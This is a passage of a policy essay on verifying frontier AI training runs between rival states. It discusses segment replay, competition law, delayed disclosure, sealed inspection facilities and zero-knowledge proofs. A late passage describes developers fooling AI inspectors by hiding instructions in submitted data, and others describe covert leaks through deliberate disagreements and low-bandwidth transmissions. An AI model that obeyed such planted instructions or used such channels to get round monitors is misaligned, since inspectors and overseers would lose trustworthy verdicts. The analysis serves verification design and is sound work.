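Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but not those of GPT-5, which scored about 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Releasing a model well behind its best is what a developer would do if weights lose value as others catch up. Alibaba's choices fit this pattern less well. It kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed even though Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the following month, scored higher. Alibaba sells cloud computing and may have wanted customers to pay for access to the model, whether or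 not it led the field.

Open weights also leave most of a training run hidden. Developers normally release only the final weights, without the optimizer state or earlier checkpoints, and enough code to use the model but not to train it from scratch. They rarely publish the full training data, sometimes because they fear copyright claims and sometimes because the data mixture is the part of the recipe they most want to keep secret. Replaying one segment of the run would therefore expose something new even from a developer with a reputation for openness.

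Complete openness is possible. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models as well as their weights. Anyone with enough chips can replay part of an OLMo run without the institute losing any secrets. But the institute has no commercial lead to defend, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what Moonshot or DeepSeek would accept.

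Reviewers of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, asked whether the company had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but said that the web pages in its data might contain some AI-generated text. It also disclosed which chips it had used. A lagging company will evidently discuss such matters when it can choose its words. The reviewers had to take DeepSeek's answers largely on trust, whereas a replay inspector could search the data for text from OpenAI's models.

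Lagging developers that publish their methods have already revealed part of what an inspector would learn from a replay. The information they still keep private, mainly about their data and the origin of their computing power, might show that they depended on a rival or broke export controls. Their open-weight releases therefore suggest that they would worry less than a leader about an inspector learning their techniques, but not that they would welcome an inspector.

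### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rivals can tell one another, which would complicate direct inspections between companies. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Exchanging technical information isn't automatically illegal under either, but it becomes risky if it lets competitors predict each other's plans and compete less.

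A European case shows how technical cooperation can break competition law. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million. Engineers from these companies and Daimler had met for years to discuss equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The Commission found that the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission did accept the engineers' work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

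Agreeing on a common format for training records would resemble agreeing on the filler neck. Agreeing to train smaller models or delay releases would be closer to what the carmakers did, even if the purpose was safety. A replay by a competitor's staff would create another problem, because the settings of a run can reveal how much computing power a company has and how large a model it is planning. A rival could use this information to predict the company's next product.

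The accord could raise the same questions. Business Standard reports that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and good practice. They can reduce the risk by discussing only safety tests, and by having an independent evaluator examine confidential material and share only its conclusions. Companies planning a merger often use a similar arrangement, called a clean team, to study each other's financial records before the deal closes.

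Competition law gives a leader a respectable reason to keep a competitor's engineers away from its code and to insist on an intermediary, which it would have preferred anyway, even though the law does not exist to protect a leader's advantage. Regulators would worry less about a leak that helped a follower catch up, which might give customers more choice, than about two companies using an exchange to coordinate. Unlike a private promise between companies to inspect one another, a statute that required replay and stated who could see the results would remove much of the legal uncertainty.

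## Delaying replay and limiting it to safe segments

A leading developer that would refuse an unrestricted replay might accept one that left out its most sensitive segments, or that delayed replaying them until they were out of date. Either restriction would reduce what a follower could learn. But leaving out segments would give a cheater somewhere to hide a violation, and delaying replay would give it time to benefit from one.

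### Closing part of a run

Suppose two states agree not to train models on certain data, such as working code for attacking power grids. One declares a run of 1,000 segments, 20 of which break the rule, and replaying a segment always exposes any violation in it. All figures in this example are illustrative.

If the inspector replays 100 segments at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

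1 − C(980, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 88%

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all 100 choices fall among the 980 clean segments. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula in a system that lets a client check whether a contractor fine-tuned a model as agreed.

If the developer may close 300 segments that contain its secrets, the inspector draws all 100 from the other 700. With the violations spread evenly across the run, 14 are in open segments and the chance of finding at least one is still about 89%. But a developer that knows which segments will stay closed can put all 20 violations there, and the chance then falls to zero however many open segments the inspector replays. Replaying later segments will not reveal the violations either because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a developer can compute every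 later step correctly from weights that an earlier violation altered, and those steps will pass.

The two sides could compromise by letting the inspector replay a small random share of the closed group. If the inspector replays each closed segment with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 violations is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 33% when *p* is 2% and 64% when *p* is 5%.

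Even a 33% chance of detection might deter cheating if the penalty were high. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that a state tempted to cheat wants to stay undetected. It will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it expects to gain. The penalty therefore has to be more than three times the gain if the chance of detection is 33%, about 1.6 times if it is 64%, and about 1.1 times if it is 88%.

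The compromise also has to protect the leader's secrets. In the earlier example, the secrets together were worth three months of lead, and each replayed segment had an independent 20% chance of leaking all of them. Suppose only the 300 sensitive segments can leak them. The table compares an open replay with one in a sealed facility that cuts the chance of a leak to 2% per segment.

| Share of sensitive segments replayed | Number replayed | Chance of catching 20 violations among them | Secrecy cost of open replay, in months | Secrecy cost of sealed replay, in months |
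|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as the rest of the run | 30 | 88% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 15 | 64% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 6 | 33% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In an open replay, cutting the number of sensitive segments from 30 to 15 saves the leader only 0.1 months, because a single leak reveals everything. It also lowers the inspector's chance of success by 24 percentage points. A low sampling rate protects the leader much better in a sealed facility, where each replay is already unlikely to leak. If leaks depend only on the inspection team, lowering the rate doesn't protect the leader unless it reaches zero.

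### Choosing follower-safe segments

A segment is follower-safe if a follower would learn nothing new from its replay. Nobody appears to have worked out rules for selecting such segments, so the methods below are suggestions.

The parties could allow replay of every segment that uses only published methods, which an inspector could check against the research literature without knowing anything about the follower. But all the segments of a run normally share one model design and much of the same code, so a single secret in the design would make the whole run sensitive. This approach would work best if the developer introduced its secrets late in the run, for example by training on ordinary web text for 700 segments and on a secret mixture of synthetic data for the last 300. Even then, replaying segment 700 requires a complete set of weights, which might be better than any the follower has.

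Another possibility is to open segments once they reach a certain age, since the parties could hardly disagree about a date. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a follower would usually gain little from eight-month-old weights. Training methods might stay valuable for longer, since a follower can match a model's performance without discovering how the leader achieved it.

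A neutral panel could compare the leader's techniques with what the follower already knows. It would then hold both sides' secrets, making its members an obvious target for spies. Neither side would have much reason to be honest with it. The leader would want to understate the follower's knowledge to close more segments, while the follower would want to claim that it already knew everything. The panel could ask the follower for proof, such as code it had committed to months earlier, but the follower would then have to show the panel its own secrets to open the leader's segments.

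Any list of closed segments helps a spy choose which records to steal. If a spy at the leader's data centre can copy the records of ten segments, on average three will be sensitive without the list, but all ten could be with it. If the closed segments start at number 701, the follower also learns that the leader changed something important at that point in the run.

The developer could commit to the list in advance and disclose a segment's status only if the inspector chose that segment. This would not hide much, because about 30 of 100 randomly chosen segments would be closed, and the inspector would notice that they all came from the end of the run. The developer could close some ordinary segments as decoys, but each decoy would be another place to hide a violation.

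Who draws up the list also matters, since a developer that marks its own segments can exclude the ones that break the rule from replay. Xia and colleagues measured how much an audit depends on where the violations fall. Their system sorts training steps by how unusual the reported figures look, then focuses its checks on the most unusual group. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, this group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which the researchers had altered the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights), but only 1 of the 15 steps they had skipped.

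The researchers then planned audits of a smaller model to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a violation. Concentrating on the unusual group took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling for two kinds of altered learning rate, but 38% more time when the violations were skipped steps outside that group. The researchers knew where the violations were when they planned these audits, which a real inspector would not. In an arms-control setting, the developer would know and could place the violations where inspectors looked least.

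To limit this abuse, the agreement could cap the closed share and require the developer to finalize the list before training. It should also set a minimum number of closed segments to replay, because a percentage alone could round down to zero in a short run. For example, 2% of 20 closed segments is 0.4 of a segment.

The hardest problem to fix is that a rule may target the methods a leader most wants to hide. Cankaya's list of rules that the United States and China might agree on includes a ban on frontier models whose reasoning people cannot read. A developer that found a better way to build such a model would probably treat the method as a major secret, so inspectors who could replay only published methods would never see it.

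Follower-safe segments work better with a cap on computing, because the inspector needs to know how much computing the closed segments used, but not which methods. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that could estimate this from the power the chips draw. The estimates would have a sizeable margin of error, so they would be more useful for catching a large hidden run than a small excess.

### Committing now and replaying later

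Phased disclosure delays inspection of sensitive segments but doesn't permanently exempt any of them. The developer commits to all its records when it trains the model, and the inspector replays the less sensitive segments straight away. After an agreed delay, the inspector draws a random sample from the rest, and the developer must produce files that match the original commitment. Cankaya would treat a missing file as a failed check, so a developer could not avoid inspection by losing its records.

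Storing the records would be cheap. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. A run of 1,000 segments has 1,001 checkpoints, or about 811 terabytes of weights. At the 2024 price that Baker and colleagues cite, $90 for two terabytes, the drives would cost about $36,000. Including optimizer states would multiply the storage cost several times, but it would still be a small fraction of the cost of training such a model, for which published estimates range from $60 million to $120 million. Guarding the files would be harder, since a commitment doesn't stop a thief from copying them.

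If a secret's value halves every four months, its value after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/4) of the original, so an eight-month delay leaves a quarter. The leader would then lose about 0.75 months instead of 3.0 from an open replay of 30 sensitive segments, and the inspector would still have an 88% chance of catching the violations. This is better than an immediate replay of 2% of the sensitive segments, in which the leader loses 2.2 months and the inspector has a 33% chance of catching them. But the four-month figure is an assumption. If secrets took eight months to lose half their value, the leader would lose 1.5 months with the same delay.

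Delaying replay can also improve the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs until inspectors have better ways to detect rigged code or data, which might deter a cheater even if today's tests are unreliable. The cheater would have to fool both the current tests and any that researchers invented before the replay.

The obvious drawback of delaying replay is that a violation goes undiscovered for longer. In the original example, the leader expects a net loss of half a month from replaying one segment on each side. Suppose it also thinks there is a 5% chance that the follower is cheating, and that each month of undiscovered cheating would shorten its lead by a month.

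| Delay | Leader's net loss of secrets, in months | Saving from the last four months of waiting | Added expected harm from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | – | – |
| 4 months | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 8 months | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 12 months | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The leader should want to wait four months but not eight. If it thought the chance of cheating was only 2%, each extra four months would add 0.08 months of expected harm, and it should accept eight months but not twelve. Long delays therefore suit states that already trust each other fairly well, and those states need inspection least.

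A follower has less reason to want any delay. An immediate replay would give it a better chance of learning something useful and would warn it sooner if the leader was cheating. Delay also does little to protect position secrets, such as the supply of banned chips that added 0.6 months to the follower's loss in the earlier example. An eight-month delay would reduce the follower's loss from exposing its training methods from 0.1 months to about 0.03, but its loss from exposing the chips could remain 0.6 months for as long as it depended on them. The same delay would reduce the leader's loss from 0.6 months to 0.15. It would also commit the follower to keeping evidence of its smuggling until the inspection.

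The harm from discovering a violation late depends on which rule was broken. A state that exceeded a computing cap could compensate by accepting a lower cap the following year. But if it had secretly trained a model that was good at attacking power grids, it could have used the model, released its weights or trained a successor on its outputs before anyone found out. The agreement could bar developers from releasing a model until inspectors had replayed the sensitive segments. A company could then keep those segments secret only by delaying sales, and few would leave a finished model unsold for eight months. The ban would also not cover models used only internally.

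### Delay when AI is advancing quickly

Suppose the whole field moves twice as fast, so that secrets lose half their value every two months instead of every four. A four-month delay then protects the leader as well as an eight-month delay did before. But the follower's secret model may also become dangerous twice as fast, so the leader can safely wait only half as long to inspect it. If both periods shrink in proportion, the parties can restore the original bargain by halving the delay. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations several times as often costs roughly that many times as much, so faster progress would make inspection more expensive. The parties could also tie the delay to an event, for instance by opening a segment once publicly available models match the model it helped train.

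The two changes may not be proportional, because a leader's old secrets may still be useful to a follower after the leader speeds up, as Anthropic has. A technique that Anthropic no longer uses could still be new to a company a year behind. If only the leader speeds up, it may need a longer delay to protect its old methods while it worries less about the follower catching up.

If an agreement slowed AI development so that followers took twice as long to rediscover the leader's methods, those methods would keep half their value after an eight-month delay instead of a quarter. The leader would then want a longer delay before replay, just when each side had become more dependent on the other's restraint. States negotiating a slowdown should therefore be wary of basing the delay on how quickly secrets went out of date before the slowdown.

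### Unannounced visits to centrifuge plants

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict between secrecy and detection. A gas-centrifuge plant enriches uranium in thousands of fast-spinning machines, joined by pipes into groups called cascades. An operator licensed to make reactor fuel could rearrange the pipes to make bomb material. Inspectors might miss this change if they measured only the uranium that officially entered and left the plant, but they might learn how the centrifuges worked if they were allowed into the cascade halls.

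The centrifuge design was valuable to commercial rivals and to countries that wanted nuclear weapons. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment firm Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Khan was an employee, not an inspector, but the case showed how much a leak could matter.

Between 1980 and 1983, the countries developing centrifuges worked out a compromise in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. They were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three Urenco countries (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany). The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, also took part. They agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. Inspectors would make roughly 4 to 12 such visits a year, depending on the size of the plant, in addition to scheduled inspections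 elsewhere on the site.

When inspectors asked to enter a hall, the operator had up to two hours to admit them. This gave it time to cover sensitive equipment, a form of managed access, but not to restore a rearranged cascade to its original layout. The inspectors followed an agreed route and looked for changes in the pipework. They did not need to see inside the centrifuges, where many of the most valuable secrets were.

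Unpredictable timing made a small number of visits effective. Suppose an operator's altered pipes would be visible for the month it needs to make the material it wants. It can avoid any visit whose date it knows. If inspectors make 12 visits a year on independently chosen random dates, the chance that at least one falls in that month is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65%. With four visits it is about 29%. These chances are close to those from replaying 5% and 2% of the closed segments.

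The IAEA has since caught an undeclared change this way. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant found that Iran had altered the connections between two cascades. Fordow had its own inspection arrangements, but they also relied on surprise.

The centrifuge compromise suggests that a leader might occasionally let inspectors into its most sensitive areas if it can control what they see. But the countries that negotiated it all had centrifuge technology and shared an interest in keeping it from everyone else. An AI follower would have no interest in protecting the leader's methods. Replay also has to run the code itself, whereas an inspector can check a pipe without opening the centrifuge. To get similar protection, an AI developer would need a facility that can run its code without showing it to the inspector.

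### Replay that returns only a verdict

Several proposals would have a sealed facility do the replay and report only whether the developer's declaration was correct. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, suggests that even sensitive data centres could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only minimal statements of compliance. Scher and Thiergart see a major drawback in having to give such a facility the code, because in some futures the code could be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons.

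Cankaya describes a facility that two hostile states could use without agreeing on a chip that both trusted:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record commitments to the traffic and send only those commitments to the inspector.
2. The inspector later chooses a random sample, and the developer loads the matching records into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
3. The developer, the inspector and a third party each have a small computer cluster in the room that they trust. All three clusters repeat the work.
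4. The room releases a result only if the clusters agree, and both sides receive the same message.

Glass splitters, which are simple enough for both sides to examine under a microscope, copy the signals so that each side can see exactly what the other's equipment sends. The inspector can use fast chips that it does not fully trust, because a separate, simpler device holds the developer's recorded answer and makes the comparison, and the chips cannot fake a match without access to that answer.

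If a sealed facility kept the chance of a leak to the 2% assumed above, the leader's net loss from one replayed segment would fall from 0.5 months to 0.05. The leader would still lose six times as much as the follower, but a small benefit from the agreement would offset its loss. But the 2% figure is a guess, and leaks of methods would be harder to prevent than leaks of weights.

Cankaya thinks it much more achievable to keep hidden transmissions from monitored servers below a few thousand bits per second than to stop them completely. Such a limit protects large files much better than small ones. At 1,000 bits per second, the 810 gigabytes of weights in the example above would take about 205 years to leak, while ten kilobytes of code, possibly enough to describe a new training method, would take 80 seconds. The draft therefore calls for much stricter protection of the sealed room, where a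 leak of a few bits could matter.

The official result can leak information too. Baker and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no answer because a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm. A rigged cluster could also send a message by deliberately disagreeing with the others, but each disagreement would convey only one bit. Sending ten kilobytes would take 80,000 disagreements, and the two sides could agree to investigate long before that.

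A sealed replay could also help the follower if the facility did not reveal which chips had trained the model. Cankaya argues that a replay does not need the type of chip used in training, because software can imitate how each type rounds numbers. If this cut the risk to China's chip supply by 90%, China's total loss from a sealed replay in the earlier comparison would drop from 0.65 months to 0.11, compared with 0.06 for the United States.

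But Cankaya has demonstrated the imitation only for text generation by a 4-billion-parameter model, not for a training run. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using it, which would limit the method to very small tests. The inspectors who check the devices on the network cables might also see the chips. A sealed facility could therefore remove most of the leader's disadvantage, but a follower with banned chips could still be reluctant to let anyone into the building.

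### What remains unproven

Nobody has shown that a sealed facility could replay part of a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that protocols for proving how a developer trained a model are still nascent, and researchers disagree about how closely a replay can match the original. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they were fine-tuning, which is a much smaller job than training from scratch, and their auditor could see the weights and data. *OVIG*, a 2026 proposal, regards exact replay as difficult to deploy in training optimised for speed. It compares gradients, the calculations that determine how each step changes the weights, and allows for small differences between machines, though a cheater might exploit that tolerance.

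Nuclear experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust. Some of their devices measure radiation from a warhead and show the inspector only whether it passed. Cankaya reports that they have succeeded only with very simple circuits. The proposed sealed room avoids the need for jointly trusted electronics by having separate machines check one another, but it would have to run far more complicated programs than a radiation detector does. The draft includes a request for security experts to look for flaws, and nobody has yet built the complete system.

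Checking some rules also requires judgement. A computer can confirm that two sets of weights match, but deciding whether a batch of data teaches a model to attack power grids is harder. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors inside the room. A developer might fool these inspectors by hiding instructions in the data it submitted, so they would need testing against deliberate attacks.

A failed replay could be especially awkward for a leader. The cause might be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspector's software, and nobody could tell which from the verdict alone. If each honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing by accident, an inspector who replays 100 segments has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

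Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector start by asking for an explanation, then run more tests, and in difficult cases ask the facility to release more information. As a last resort, the inspector's staff might read the code themselves. The leader would then lose the protection that had persuaded it to accept inspection. A follower might exaggerate its suspicions to see more. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand what evidence would justify each further step, and by letting a third party examine the code first.

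### How long it might take and what it might cost

Another approach would keep the developer's secrets off the inspector's computers altogether. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer repeat a challenged training step on its own chips and prove that the results fit its earlier commitments, without revealing the model's weights, data or detailed design. If at least 1% of the entries in a table of results were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss the error only about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

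Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of that increase by proving a random sample of the calculations and doing the heavy computing outside the proof. The table compares their estimates with Cankaya's targets and with their own estimate for purpose-built chips.

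| Approach | Time | Cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room made from existing parts | Weeks or months to deploy, as a design goal | Below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%, also as a goal | Working draft; complete system not built |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | About 36 months to a deployable proof of concept | About 2–10% added to the cost of training | Design with 13 open problems |
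| New chips made for verification | 6 to 10 years | No estimate given | Would need design, manufacture and certification |

The 2–10% figure would amount to $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million training run. Most of it would pay for making the run exactly repeatable. Exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. A larger run may have to split each layer of the model across several chips. With existing software, exact repeatability would then reduce the communication speed between those chips by 64% to 89%, so the estimate assumes that someone will write faster software.

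The biggest technical risk is proving backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. Earlier systems have proved parts of the training of larger models, but using simpler arithmetic than the chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation would force them to rethink the protocol.

If the timetable holds, a proof of concept would arrive in mid-2029. At first it would cover only the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. It would not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are both mixture-of-experts models, so the first version could not verify how two of the best-known Chinese developers trained them. An American developer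 with a dense model could be inspected years before those two Chinese developers, and would have good reason to object.
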